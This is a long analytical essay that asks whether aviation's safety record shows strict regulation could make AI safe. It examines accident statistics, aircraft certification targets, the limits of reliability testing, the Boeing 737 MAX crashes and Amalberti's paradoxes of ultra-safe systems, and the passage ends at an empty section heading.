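# Aviation's safety record as evidence that strict regulation can make AI safe

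## The argument and the safety record behind it

Commercial aviation, the carriage of passengers and cargo by air for payment, began as a dangerous business and is now among the safest ways to travel. Governments regulate it closely: they license pilots, approve aircraft designs before they enter service and investigate crashes. Some people who work on AI policy point to this history when they call for an AI regulator on the model of the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). Their argument has four steps:

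1. Flying was once dangerous.
2. It is now very safe.
3. Regulation made it so.
4. Similar regulation would do the same for AI.

Reliable accident counts show that flying was once dangerous and has become safe. It is much harder to determine whether regulation caused the improvement, and the case for treating AI the same way depends on the answer.

### Who regulates flying

Federal regulation of U.S. aviation began with the Air Commerce Act of May 1926, which required the Secretary of Commerce to license pilots, certify aircraft and enforce air traffic rules. The industry had asked for the law. According to the FAA's *A Brief History of the Federal Aviation Administration*, its leaders believed the airplane could not reach its commercial potential unless the government improved safety standards. The U.S. Centennial of Flight Commission recounts that they also hoped federal rules would give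 the public confidence, while opponents distrusted government interference or wanted to leave the matter to the states.

The FAA took over these duties in 1958. It writes the safety rules and certifies aircraft designs, formally finding that they meet the rules before they enter service. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates accidents but has no authority to regulate. Congress set it up inside the Department of Transportation in 1967 and made it fully independent in 1974, because an accident may expose faults in the department's own rules. The 193 member states of the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency, agree on common standards, which national authorities then enforce.

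### The long decline in risk

The best long series comes from Arnold Barnett, a management professor at MIT, and his former student Jan Reig Torra, who published its latest instalment in August 2024. They measure death risk per boarding, the chance that a passenger on a random commercial flight is killed, by dividing the number of passengers killed worldwide by the number carried. They include deaths from deliberate attacks as well as accidents. *Study: Flying keeps getting safer*, from MIT News, gives the figures in the middle column below, and the right-hand column follows from them.

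| Period | Death risk per boarding | Improvement on the period before |
|---|---|---|
| 1968–1977 | 1 in 350,000 | |
| 1978–1987 | 1 in 750,000 | 2.1 times |
| 1988–1997 | 1 in 1.3 million | 1.7 times |
| 1998–2007 | 1 in 2.7 million | 2.1 times |
| 2008–2017 | 1 in 7.9 million | 2.9 times |
| 2018–2022 | 1 in 13.7 million | 1.7 times |

The risk fell about 39-fold from the top row to the bottom, and the midpoints of those two periods are about 47 years apart. On average, the risk halved roughly every nine years, a fall of a little over 7 per cent a year. The pace has not slowed, which is surprising because the easy improvements presumably came first.

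For decades Barnett preferred a different measure, death risk per flight, which weights each crash by the share of passengers killed. It ignores distance because a flight's length has almost nothing to do with its danger. Barnett (2018), in *Airline Safety*, explains why he changed his mind. Aircraft in fatal accidents in 2008–2017 carried 62 passengers on average, compared with 102 for all scheduled flights. Because small aircraft crash more often and most passengers travel in larger ones, a per-flight figure overstates the risk to a typical passenger.

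The world average also hides large differences between countries. Barnett and Reig Torra sort countries into three groups by their safety records. In the safest group, which includes the United States, the European Union, China and Japan, the risk in 2018–2022 was about 1 in 80 million. The risk was about the same in the middle group, which includes India, Brazil and Turkey. In the rest of the world, the risk was roughly 1 in 2.2 million, 36.5 times that of the safest group.

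The series does not count deaths from Covid-19. The two researchers estimated separately that infections caught on aircraft led to about 4,760 deaths worldwide between March 2020 and December 2022, including deaths among people whom passengers later infected. *Flying on a plane is safer now than ever before, study finds* (Desmarais, 2024) quotes them calling these estimates "necessarily imprecise" and possibly too high. They still judge that, in the two safer groups of countries, infections caught on aircraft killed far more people than crashes and attacks, which killed 153 passengers there in five years. So "safe" here means safe from crashes and attacks, which aviation authorities have long worked to control.

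### Units of risk, and the accidents of 2025 and 2026

Aviation statistics use several units that can't be compared directly. Deaths per boarding measure the risk to a passenger. Accidents per flight measure how often something goes badly wrong, whether or not anyone dies. Engineers who design and certify aircraft use failures per flight hour, and most failures never become accidents because a backup takes over. ICAO's accident rate for 2025 was 2.2 per million departures, or about one in 450,000. Only 4 of the 85 accidents that year killed anyone, so the rate is not equivalent to a passenger's risk of death in the 1970s, although the two numbers are similar.

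The criteria for counting accidents also change. *IATA Annual Safety Report 2024*, a notice from the European regulator EASA, gives the 2024 accident rate as 1.13 per million flights, the figure first published by the International Air Transport Association (IATA), the airlines' trade body. After revising its criteria, IATA now gives 1.42 for the same year.

The newest reports show fewer accidents but more deaths. In its July 2026 safety report, ICAO counted 85 accidents on scheduled flights in 2025, down from 95 the year before. Four were fatal, down from 10, but deaths rose from 296 to 387. IATA (2026), which includes cargo flights and applies its own threshold for damage, counted 51 accidents, 8 of them fatal, and 394 deaths on board.

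One crash accounts for two thirds of ICAO's total. On 12 June 2025 an Air India Boeing 787 lost power after take-off from Ahmedabad and crashed, killing 241 of the 242 people aboard and 19 on the ground. Investigators were still working on the case in July 2026, according to the Flight Safety Foundation. In January 2025 a PSA Airlines jet and a US Army helicopter had collided near Washington, killing 67 people. That accident is a problem for anyone who holds up the FAA as a model, because there had been warning signs. *An 'aerial version of Moore's Law' has dramatically improved safety* (Ma, 2025) recounts that the agency set up an independent review team in 2023 after a run of close calls, and that the team pointed to funding problems, old technology and a shortage of air traffic controllers.

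According to Flight Safety Australia, an Air Canada Express jet struck a fire truck while landing at LaGuardia in New York in March 2026, and both pilots died. In September a cargo Boeing 767 overran a runway in Miami and killed five people on the ground. By the end of November, no airline crash in 2026 had killed nearly as many people as the Air India crash, and the year's deadliest accident, which killed 69, involved a Colombian military transport.

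Fatal accidents are now so rare that the yearly count varies considerably by chance alone. IATA's average for 2021–2025 is six a year. If fatal accidents happen independently at that rate, about seven years in ten will have between four and eight, so IATA's count of eight for 2025 is unremarkable and doesn't show that the trend has broken. The death toll varies more because it also depends on how large and how full the aircraft were. By Barnett's count, 12 people died in 2017 and 473 in 2018. Airbus' *Traffic and Accidents in 2025* uses a ten-year moving average to smooth out this variation.

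ICAO's rate of 78 deaths per billion passengers in 2025 is about 1 in 13 million, worse than the roughly 1 in 20 million expected from the long-term trend. But ICAO (2025) reported only 72 deaths for 2023, and 2023 to 2025 together had 755 deaths among some 14 billion passengers. That is about 1 in 18 million, which is close to the trend, though the match is only approximate because ICAO's definitions differ somewhat from Barnett's. One bad year has therefore not ended the decline, but these figures can't establish that it will continue.

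### How much of the decline regulation explains

The researchers who compiled the series do not claim that regulation produced the safety record. According to MIT News, in *Study: Commercial air travel is safer than ever*, Barnett has said that he evaluates the numbers without explaining what caused them, and that he would welcome research into the reasons. When pressed for causes, he has suggested a mixture of technology such as collision-avoidance systems, extensive training, and the work of bodies such as the FAA and the NTSB. The series also begins 42 years after the Air Commerce Act, so it has no unregulated period as a baseline and cannot show how safe flying would have been without the rules.

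Several things other than regulation could explain aviation's safety record. Jet engines fail far less often than the piston engines they replaced. Crews can navigate more accurately, and warning systems alert them to high ground and other aircraft. Pilots can use simulators to practise emergencies that would be too dangerous to rehearse in the air. Airlines also have their own reasons to avoid crashes, which destroy expensive aircraft, frighten customers and bring lawsuits.

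These causes are hard to separate from regulation, because regulators often decided how fast a technology spread. Engineers at a private manufacturer developed the ground proximity warning system, which warns pilots when they are about to fly into terrain. The FAA ordered airlines to install it after an airliner flew into a Virginia mountainside in 1974. Congress similarly required collision-avoidance equipment in 1987. The lives saved by these devices can be credited to both the technology and the rules that required it.

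There is good theoretical reason to think that unregulated airlines would have spent less on safety. Savage (2021), in *Economics of Transportation Safety*, argues that differences in safety between carriers would be no problem if passengers understood the risks and chose freely among them. But crashes are too rare to reveal which airline is careful, so a carrier can cut maintenance or training, keep charging the fares of a safe airline and keep the savings until someone notices. It saves money immediately, while any resulting crash comes later. Savage rates poor information and short-sighted carriers as the most serious market failures in commercial passenger transport, well ahead of harm to bystanders.

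Liability helps, but it applies only after a crash, and an airline close to bankruptcy has little to fear from a judgment it could never pay. Compulsory insurance makes airlines pay now for the risk of a future crash, but it also makes them somewhat less careful. Minimum standards set a baseline for safety, provided that someone enforces them. Savage treats these remedies as complements. His argument supports having a regulator, but it does not include an estimate of how many of the 5.3 halvings a regulator produced.

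The closest thing to an experiment was the Airline Deregulation Act of 1978, which ended the US government's control of airlines' routes and fares but left the safety rules in place. Critics feared that airlines competing on price would skimp on safety, much as Savage's theory would predict, yet flying in the United States became extremely safe under competition. Barnett (2005), in *Is It Safe?*, puts the death risk on US domestic jets in 1990–1999 at 1 in 15 million per flight, slightly better than the 1 in 13 million for rich countries' domestic jets as a group. He found no accidental deaths on such US flights in 2000–2004, though the attacks of September 2001 erased the gain. Safety evidently did not depend on protected fares, but since the safety rules stayed in force, deregulation doesn't show whether safety depended on them.

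Differences between countries are more informative. Barnett groups his data by nation because national governments make the important safety rules. The countries with the worst records have improved about as fast as the leaders. Their risk fell from 1 in 400,000 in 1998–2007 to 1 in 1.2 million in the following decade, then roughly halved in 2018–2022. But they have not caught up, which Barnett (2020) finds troubling in *Aviation Safety*. The parallel decline suggests causes that all countries share, above all better aircraft and equipment, most of it built to American or European certification rules. The lasting gap must have local causes. Possible ones include poor airports, older fleets and weak oversight. ICAO's audits of oversight give states an average score of 69 per cent, and the main weaknesses include shortages of qualified staff and poor follow-up of known problems.

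Some countries did change groups. The eastern European members of the EU had no passenger deaths in 2008–2017, and China's risk was about a tenth of that in comparable countries. Both had tightened oversight, but they had also grown richer and bought newer aircraft.

Barnett found that on jet routes between rich and developing countries in 2000–2004, airlines from both groups had the same death risk, 1 in 1.5 million per flight. If strict supervision at home were the main reason airlines are safe, the rich countries' airlines should have done better. But five years of data contain few crashes, and a developing country's airline that flies to New York or London must also satisfy the authorities there. Private checks may matter as well. Airlines that have passed IATA's safety audit had 0.98 accidents per million flights in 2025, against 2.55 for the others, though careful airlines are presumably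 more likely to seek the audit.

The last comparison is with private flying, which the FAA also oversees. General aviation in the United States, which is mostly private and recreational flying, has roughly one fatal accident per 100,000 flight hours. IATA's figure for airlines worldwide is one per 5.6 million flights, or one per 11 million hours at about two hours a flight, so the general aviation rate is around a hundred times higher. Having an FAA is therefore clearly not enough. But the FAA also requires far less of private pilots than of airlines, and private pilots fly simpler aircraft, often alone, with less training and no company supporting them. Stricter rules and professional operation go together, so the comparison cannot separate their effects. They also go together in business flying. AIN (2026) counted nine deaths in US-registered business jets in the first half of 2026, including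 the first on record in fractional ownership, in which several owners share a professionally managed aircraft under tighter rules than ordinary private flying.

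## How certification and accident investigation make aircraft safe

An airliner is safe partly because regulators certify it before it enters service and partly because they order corrections after something fails. How much each contributes is harder to determine than the official procedure suggests.

### The one-in-a-billion target

Certification begins with a list of what the aircraft's systems do. For each function, the manufacturer's engineers work out what would happen if it stopped or went wrong, and they grade the result by severity. The worse the effect, the rarer the failure has to be. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), which is guidance for makers of large airliners, gives these limits:

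| Severity | Typical effect | Highest average probability per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew | 1 in 1,000 |
| Major | Significantly smaller safety margins, possibly injuries | 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injuries to a few people | 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | Several deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft | 1 in 1 billion |

The last figure came from rough arithmetic about Concorde, the Anglo-French supersonic airliner. In the 1960s British regulators put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours and estimated that failures of aircraft systems caused a tenth of them. They therefore wanted Concorde's systems to cause no more than one such accident in 10 million hours. Adding up every hazard to check the total was impractical, so they assumed that an aircraft has at most a hundred ways to fail catastrophically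 and allowed each to happen at most once in a billion hours. The FAA adopted the approach in 1982 and still uses the number, which applies to each type of catastrophic failure separately, not to an airliner's overall crash rate.

Besides meeting the probability limit, designers must assume that any single part can break on any flight. With very narrow exceptions, no such failure is allowed to be catastrophic, however unlikely it is. The FAA also will not accept a calculated probability of one in a billion for a failure that experience indicates can happen.

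### Why testing cannot prove it

To demonstrate the target by testing one system, a manufacturer would have to run it without a failure for a billion hours, which is more than 114,000 years. For 95 per cent confidence, the test would have to last about three times as long. Running copies side by side doesn't shorten the test enough. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli considered a target ten times stricter, one failure in a billion ten-hour flights. Testing for that target would take about 114,000 years with ten copies and 114 years with 10,000.

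The two NASA researchers also considered whether engineers could fix faults as they appear and extrapolate from the improvement. Using data from six test programs, they estimated that finding the last bug that mattered would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years, depending on the program.

Engineers close the gap with redundancy: they fit backups so that one part can fail without bringing down the whole system. Suppose each of two parts has a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing during a flight. If the failures are independent, the chance that both parts fail is

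1/10,000 × 1/10,000 = 1/100,000,000.

Tests can establish the 1 in 10,000, and multiplication supplies the rest. But suppose that 1 per cent of each part's failures have a cause that disables both, such as a fire, or a mechanic who makes the same mistake twice. The chance of losing both parts to that shared cause is

1/100 × 1/10,000 = 1/1,000,000.

The pair is now about a hundred times more likely to fail than first calculated, and a third backup exposed to the same cause would hardly help. To keep the shared cause from adding more than the original 1 in 100 million to the chance that both parts fail, engineers would have to ensure that it accounts for fewer than one in 10,000 of each part's failures.

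Manufacturers search for common-cause failures, in which a single cause disables a system and its backups. They check each zone of the aircraft for equipment that could damage its neighbours. They also study outside events such as lightning and burst tyres, and look for design or maintenance errors that could affect every backup. Physically separate computers with their own power supplies are unlikely to wear out at the same moment, but separation does much less against design errors, because copies of the same program contain the same mistakes.

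Writing several versions of the program separately doesn't solve this either, because the reliability calculation assumes that the versions fail independently, and no feasible test can confirm that. Butler and Finelli describe an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which 27 versions of one program each processed a million inputs and failed together far more often than independence would predict. The experiment could detect this only because the programs were fairly unreliable. If each version failed once in 100,000 hours and versions failed together once in 10 million, a century of testing would probably reveal no joint failure, and engineers who inferred independence from that result would overrate the system's reliability about 300-fold.

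### Downer's explanation

In *The Aviation Paradox* (2017), John Downer, who studies science and technology at the University of Bristol, argues that every test and model leaves something out and that engineers cannot be sure which omissions matter. For example, the FAA requires engine makers to fire freshly killed birds from a cannon into an engine running at full power. Experts still disagree about which birds to use, how many, and how fast to fire them. Birds also fly in flocks, so a strike on one engine makes a strike on the other more likely.

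In most engineering such gaps do little harm, but when the permitted risk is one in a billion, a single overlooked circumstance can add more risk than that. Downer concludes that predictions of such low risks cannot work in principle. His paradox is that airliners nevertheless turn out to be about as reliable as the calculations predict.

Accident records support the overall limit on catastrophic systems failures better than the limits for individual failures. Airlines make about 39 million scheduled flights a year, or nearly 80 million flight hours if each lasts two hours. The overall limit of one catastrophic systems failure per 10 million hours would allow about eight a year, and IATA's recent average is six fatal accidents a year from all causes. But the world fleet takes about 13 years to fly a billion hours, so the one-in-a-billion limit for a particular failure on a particular aircraft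 type remains largely untested.

Downer argues that aviation experts do not really rely on the calculations. They look at how earlier aircraft performed, satisfy themselves that the changes will do no harm, and expect the new aircraft to be about as reliable as the old ones. This works because manufacturers change their designs only in small steps, which he calls design stability. They have refined the same basic airframe for almost seventy years. Electronic flight controls and composite materials promised large savings in weight and fuel, but manufacturers waited to adopt them until military aircraft had used both for decades.

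The FAA's guidance supports Downer's account of how certification works but weakens his complaint that regulators present reliability as something they can simply measure. For simple, conventional systems, the FAA accepts a good service record on closely similar equipment as possible evidence that even a catastrophic failure is sufficiently improbable. It also treats the numbers as a supplement to engineering judgment.

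Keeping a design stable lets engineers predict its reliability, but the design has to change to become safer. Downer attributes this improvement to what the historian Edward Constant called recursive practice, in which engineers investigate failures, correct the design and keep the rest stable so that the lesson still applies. In January and April 1954, for example, two de Havilland Comets broke up because stress had cracked the metal at the corners of their rectangular windows, a weakness that pressure tests had missed. Airliners have had rounded windows ever since.

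### Concorde, reactors and the limits of the method

Downer uses Concorde as his example of what happens without design stability. Its speed required a new wing, new landing gear, heat-resistant alloys and a nose that moved so that the pilots could see the runway. Only 14 aircraft entered service. They made about 50,000 flights in 27 years, and one crashed near Paris in July 2000. Downer calculates from this record that Concorde was at least ten times less reliable than conventional airliners, and he thinks regulators should have refused to approve it.

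One accident is weak evidence for such a comparison. A single crash in 50,000 flights is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about one in 9,000 to one in 2 million, and the lowest rate in that range is no worse than the average risk of flying in those decades. But this uncertainty supports his broader point, since nobody could have learned from so few flights whether Concorde met the target regulators had devised for it.

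Nuclear reactors have the same problem on a larger scale. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission assesses new designs with similar calculations, but the world had only about 400 commercial reactors in 2011. Even if all of them had run without an accident since the start of the nuclear age, their combined hours would have been about ten times too few to demonstrate the required reliability. Reactors also differ far more than airliners do, and builders adapt each one to its site, so operating one reactor provides less evidence about the others. Downer cites an estimate of one serious meltdown per 3,000 reactor-years, or one every seven or eight years for 400 reactors.

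Downer concludes that aviation regulators and manufacturers learned slowly, through many deaths, how to build one kind of machine. The regulators have not found a general method for making complex technology safe, so making a fundamentally different machine equally reliable would mean starting almost from the beginning. *Rational Accidents* (Downer, 2024) develops the argument at book length. Downer uses the title phrase for failures caused by reasonable but mistaken beliefs. He thinks engineers should expect such failures because no set of tests is complete.

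Constant himself argued that philosophical doubts about testing matter little in practice, since most technology works most of the time. Downer accepts this for ordinary reliability but not for one failure in a billion hours. Slayton and Spinardi found that many aviation engineers regard the move to composites as a radical innovation, which suggests that airliners have changed more than Downer allows. He replies that the industry is so cautious that it calls even modest changes radical. This reply is weak because he has no independent measure of how large a change must be before old experience stops applying.

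Devanney, a commentator who wants nuclear regulation to copy the FAA, gives more credit to testing. He praises the agency for demanding pass-or-fail tests of full-scale prototypes under rules it doesn't change retroactively. Such tests can prove that a wing will carry its load, and reactor builders could use them more. But they can't reveal a combination of events that occurs once in many millions of hours, so they answer only part of Downer's argument.

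### How the industry learns from failures

Recursive practice needs failures to study, preferably nonfatal ones, and information about them has to reach everyone who could repeat them. In 1974, TWA Flight 514 descended too early on its way to Washington's Dulles airport and hit a Virginia mountainside, killing all 92 people aboard. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly missed the ground. United warned its own pilots, but no system passed the warning to other airlines.

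The United States then set up a national programme for incident reporting, which NASA has run since 1976. Pilots, controllers and mechanics report to NASA, which cannot punish them and removes their names before sharing what it learns. The FAA generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the person reports it within ten days, though crimes and accidents are not protected. Regulators give up some enforcement in exchange for information they would otherwise never receive.

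After an accident, an independent body investigates. International rules make prevention the sole purpose of the investigation, and US law keeps the NTSB's accident reports out of lawsuits for damages. The board then issues recommendations. The FAA may reject them, but the Department of Transportation must reply within 90 days and explain any refusal. If the FAA agrees, it can issue an airworthiness directive, a legally binding order to inspect or repair every aircraft of a type, or to operate it in a certain way, so one crash can lead to changes in thousands of aircraft.

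After the 1974 crash, the FAA required airliners to carry a ground proximity warning system. US airliners flew into terrain much less often afterwards, though this was partly because controllers' radar also began to warn of aircraft flying too low. The early system measured only the height above the ground directly below, so it gave little warning of steep ground ahead. In 1995 an American Airlines jet hit a mountain near Cali, Colombia, seconds after the alarm sounded, and 159 people died. Engineers had already been developing a version that compares the aircraft's position with a stored terrain map, and in 2000 the FAA made such equipment compulsory.

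### The Boeing 737 MAX

Approval in advance and correction after an accident both failed with the Boeing 737 MAX. A Lion Air crash in Indonesia killed 189 people in October 2018, and an Ethiopian Airlines crash killed 157 in March 2019 (JURIST, *House committee finds failings at Boeing and FAA in 737 MAX probe*, 2020).

On paper, the 737 MAX had a stable design. It was the twelfth derivative of the 737, according to the House Transportation Committee's *The Boeing 737 MAX Aircraft* (2020), and the FAA approved it in March 2017 by amending an existing certificate. The original 737 dated from 1967. Under the FAA's rules for changed products, a manufacturer must show that the altered parts and anything they affect meet the agency's requirements, but it need not reassess the rest of the aircraft.

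The MAX had new engines and a new software function called MCAS, which could push the nose down by moving the horizontal stabilizer on the tail. Boeing first designed MCAS for sharp turns at high speed, then extended it to low speeds and made it more powerful. It relied on one sensor at a time to measure the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. On both flights a false reading triggered it repeatedly, and the pilots lost control.

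Boeing had graded an unwanted activation of MCAS as less than catastrophic, partly because it assumed that pilots would correct the problem at once. The ban on catastrophic single failures therefore did not apply, even though this looks like exactly what it should prevent. The severity grade determines which protections a system needs, and assigning it depends more on human judgment than on calculation.

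The FAA asked the Joint Authorities Technical Review, a panel from its own staff, NASA and nine foreign authorities, to examine what had gone wrong. The panel's report, *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), found that the FAA had followed its process for changed products, but that the process did not adequately consider the combined effect of many changes. Boeing had reused data and assumptions from an earlier aircraft and never submitted an assessment of MCAS as a complete function. Some safety documents were not updated as the software grew more powerful. Because MCAS was removed from the draft crew manual, the FAA's training evaluators did not fully understand it.

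Boeing employees acting for the FAA had done much of the certification work, an arrangement called delegation. Most aviation authorities delegate, because manufacturers have expertise that governments lack, and the panel did not consider this unsafe in itself. But the FAA knew too little about MCAS to judge Boeing's work independently. Its office overseeing Boeing was short of staff, and some of its engineers had limited experience of key technical aspects of the aircraft. The panel also heard of undue pressure on the Boeing employees who acted for the agency.

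The House Transportation Committee's *After 18-Month Investigation, Chairs DeFazio and Larsen Release Final Committee Report* (2020) is harsher. It blames the 737 MAX crashes on Boeing's faulty assumptions and lack of openness, and on "grossly insufficient oversight by the FAA". The Democratic majority's staff wrote the report, and Republicans on the committee called it partisan, according to Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says*. But the international panel had reached a similar conclusion about oversight a year earlier, so that finding does not depend on the Democratic staff's report.

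The FAA also acted too late to prevent the second crash. Nine days after the first, it issued an emergency directive that added a procedure for pilots to the flight manual but left the software unchanged. The second aircraft crashed four months later. China and the European Union grounded the MAX before the FAA did on 13 March 2019. The FAA let it fly again in November 2020, after Boeing changed MCAS to compare two sensors and limited how often it could act.

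### Strict rules and weak scrutiny

The 737 MAX crashes are stronger evidence against weak scrutiny than against strict regulation. Engineers already knew that a safety-critical system should not depend on one sensor, and a regulator with enough specialists and full information could have challenged Boeing's severity grade. In *What Boeing's Door-Plug Debacle Says About the Future of Aviation Safety*, Downer also attributes the crashes to avoidable design shortcomings, which distinguishes them from the unforeseeable failures his theory describes.

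Relaxed regulation was only part of the problem. When rules are stricter for new designs than for old ones, manufacturers have a reason to keep modifying old aircraft. The MAX's long ancestry also encouraged regulators to trust service experience that did not cover MCAS. The Joint Authorities Technical Review warned that complying with every rule does not guarantee safety, because rules cannot cover every way in which complex systems interact.

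Congress passed a law to reform certification in December 2020. The FAA's 2024 guidance implements one of its requirements, that manufacturers clearly document how systems can fail and how quickly pilots are expected to respond. Better documentation would have helped with MCAS, but it does not ensure that aircraft are assembled correctly. In January 2024 a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX 9 as it climbed away from Portland. Nobody died, and early evidence indicated that bolts were missing. Downer saw the accident as a sign that Boeing was losing the habits that had made its aircraft reliable, and he doubts that regulators can restore them by decree. Regulators can demand more scrutiny for a new design than for a light modification, but they cannot perfectly define which changes count as light.

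## Amalberti's paradoxes and the cost of added safety rules

After an accident, regulators usually add rules or checks. René Amalberti, a French doctor and psychologist, has spent much of his career asking whether this still works once accidents are very rare. In *Navigating Safety* (Amalberti, 2013), he recounts that in the late 1980s he helped Airbus, Air France and ICAO develop courses that teach airline crews to work together. Until 1999 he headed safety and human factors (the study of how people perform and make mistakes at work) at the Joint Aviation Authorities, through which European regulators wrote common rules.

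"The paradoxes of almost totally safe transportation systems", published by Amalberti in *Safety Science* in 2001, concerns ultra-safe systems, which have about one disastrous accident or fewer per ten million events. Amalberti doubted that any system could become much safer than that by doing more of what had made it so safe.

### When old remedies stop working

Amalberti argued that the right remedy depends on how safe a system already is. Basic rules, training and better equipment bring large gains where accidents are common, but an ultra-safe system has already made most of those gains. For such systems, he recommended keeping existing measures at their present level and adding different ones instead of tightening the old ones.

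Amalberti, Auroy and colleagues developed this idea by comparing industries in *Five System Barriers to Achieving Ultrasafe Health Care* (2005). Mountaineers who climb more than three of the Himalayas' 8,000-metre peaks have a greater than 1 in 30 chance of dying, and such a dangerous activity first needs a limit on what anyone may attempt. Surgery kills nearly 1 patient in 10,000, while anaesthesia kills about 1 in a million healthy patients. The researchers link this difference to how standardised the work is. Patients choose a surgeon by name but treat anaesthetists, like airline pilots, as interchangeable. The safest industries have already standardised their work and need to simplify their rules. The comparison between surgery and anaesthesia is only suggestive, because surgery is more dangerous for many other reasons.

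Amalberti also warned that adding more of the same safety measures can undo earlier gains. In the early 2000s, European aviation regulators issued more than 200 new policies, guidance documents and rules a year and never withdrew the old ones. According to Amalberti and his co-authors, little was known about which of these affected safety, and pilots broke more rules as the rules became harder to apply. The paper gives no figures for the increase in violations.

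Protective equipment can also cause accidents if crews misunderstand it. In November 2001 American Airlines Flight 587 lost its tail fin after take-off from New York, and 265 people died. Waycaster, Matsumura and colleagues (2018) recount in *Review of Regulatory Emphasis on Transportation Safety in the United States, 2002–2009* that the first officer had pushed the rudder pedals too hard, alternating between left and right. Many pilots wrongly believed that a limiter on the rudder would prevent structural damage however they moved the pedals.

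The article also argues that small errors help operators stay in control. Amalberti estimates that people at work make several errors an hour and correct most of them. Each correction gives them practice and shows them how well they are coping. The number of errors is therefore a poor measure of accident risk, and a failure to notice and correct them is a better warning sign. A regulator that tries to eliminate every error may also remove the feedback that operators rely on.

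### Rules and skill

*Navigating Safety* places these arguments in a life cycle that Amalberti thinks most large technologies follow. First, a few inventors take great risks, mostly with their own lives. Decades of commercial growth follow, during which engineering improvements make the product much safer and the public tolerates accidents. From 1935 to 1955 airliners were more dangerous than the last Zeppelins, but people accepted the crashes because aeroplanes promised so much. Strict safety rules, separate safety departments and frequent lawsuits arrive late, when accidents are already rare. One notorious accident can then end the use of an ageing technology if a replacement is ready, as happened to passenger airships after the Hindenburg disaster.

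If strict regulation comes mainly to industries that are already safe, finding it in a safe industry is poor evidence that it made the industry safe. But Amalberti's life cycle fits US aviation only in part. It describes the later buildup of rules better than their origin, since federal regulation began when flying was still dangerous.

Amalberti distinguishes "controlled safety", which comes from rules and standard procedures, from "managed safety", which comes from the skill of the people doing the work. He argues that increasing controlled safety reduces managed safety. *The Keys to a Successful Systemic Approach to Risk Management* (Amalberti, 2013), a chapter of the same book, explains how this happens. Good procedures prevent most difficult situations, so staff seldom face one and lose the habit of making hard choices, such as sacrificing one goal to save another. They are then less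 able to improvise when something happens that no procedure covers. Airlines can counter this by rehearsing emergencies in simulators, but they can only rehearse those that somebody has thought of.

Rules and skill do not always conflict. *Compliance and initiative* (Costa, Silva and colleagues, 2024) describes a Brazilian unit that makes radioactive drugs, where auditors had found that staff skipped a required second check of the equipment. The colleague who should have made the check was busy with other work, and the operator had developed his own careful way of checking each part as he assembled it. The researchers conclude that compliance and initiative can support each other when rules fit the work. The study covers a single unit and does not establish that the operator's method was as safe as the required one.

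Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, criticizes a related school of thought, Safety-II, which in her view relies almost entirely on the adaptability of front-line staff. In *Safety III*, Leveson (2020) argues that engineers must build resilience into the whole system, and that leaving resilience to operators has caused many unnecessary deaths. In a later paper, also called *Safety III*, Leveson (2026) credits this systems approach with significantly lower accident rates, particularly in aviation. Amalberti agrees that procedures for front-line staff are not enough, but if Leveson is right, good design can provide some of the flexibility that he expects strict rules to destroy.

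### Why demands rise as accidents fall

Amalberti observes that the public becomes less tolerant of accidents as they become rarer. People blame a crash on insufficient knowledge while a technology is young, but once it is mature they assume someone put money or convenience ahead of safety. Rare accidents also receive heavy news coverage, and they tend to be large because aircraft carry more people and tunnels carry more traffic.

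His clearest example is the Mont Blanc tunnel fire of March 1999, which killed 39 people. France then spent about 50 million euros on a few major Alpine tunnels where few other people had died in 20 years. According to Amalberti, this was more than the state spent on all road safety over the same period, although more than 8,000 people were dying on French roads each year.

Telling passengers more about technical faults does not always calm them. After a series of crashes in August 2005, French charter airlines began to follow the rules strictly and to disclose such faults, and some passengers refused to board. Within two years, some of the airlines had gone back to disclosing as little as possible.

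### How many safe flights prove that flying is safe

As accidents become rarer, it also becomes harder to tell whether a new rule has done any good. Suppose every flight has the same small chance *p* of an accident. The chance of completing *N* flights without one is (1 − *p*)^*N*, or approximately e^(−*pN*). This falls to 5 per cent when *pN* is about 3. After *N* accident-free flights, one can therefore be 95 per cent confident that the accident rate is no higher than

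3/*N*.

Showing that the accident rate is below one in ten million flights takes 30 million flights without an accident. An airline with 1,000 flights a day would need 82 years to fly that many. A single accident during the count would raise the number needed to about 47 million.

Even the 39 million flights that the world's airlines make each year are too few to judge a new rule quickly. At one disastrous accident per ten million flights, there would be about four a year, and a rule that halved the rate would reduce this to two. These numbers vary so much by chance that detecting the improvement reliably would take roughly a decade of records from before the change and another decade from after it, and much else would have changed by then. Amalberti's claim that extra rules do harm is just as hard to test.

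### Evidence from Norwegian railways

Elvik and Voll (2014), in *Challenges of improving safety in very safe transport systems*, looked for Amalberti's paradoxes in Norwegian railway records from 1962 to 2011. The railways had only two major accidents in those 50 years, so estimates of their safety depend heavily on the period chosen. Driving a car was about 5 times as dangerous as taking a train based on figures for 1992–2011, but about 35 times as dangerous based on figures for 2002–2011, which exclude a crash that killed 19 people in 2000.

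With so few accidents to study, the railways turned to incident reporting. Reports rose from 2,722 in 2002 to 15,995 in 2011. The increase could mean that hazards were growing, that staff were noticing and controlling them better, or that staff had become more willing to report. Accidents per report fell steeply until 2007, which suggests better control, but then stopped falling. Elvik and Voll could not determine which explanation was right.

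They did find people relying on the safety equipment. Trains passed signals at danger almost 700 times a year, often because the signal was faulty, and none of these events after 2000 led to a collision. An automatic system brakes trains that approach a red signal too fast, and one driver admitted sometimes letting it stop the train for him. At the Alnabru shunting yard, which had gone nearly 40 years without a serious accident, staff did not know of a rule requiring parking brakes on trains left for more than four hours. In 2010 an operator released a track brake by mistake, and a set of empty container wagons rolled out of control down to Oslo harbour.

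Even so, the accident rate per train kilometre on Norwegian railways fell by more than 80 per cent over the 50 years. It rose slightly after 2007, but Elvik and Voll think this may only have been a return to normal after some unusually good years. The railways had several of the problems that Amalberti described, but reached no evident limit to how safe they could become.

### Airlines since 2001

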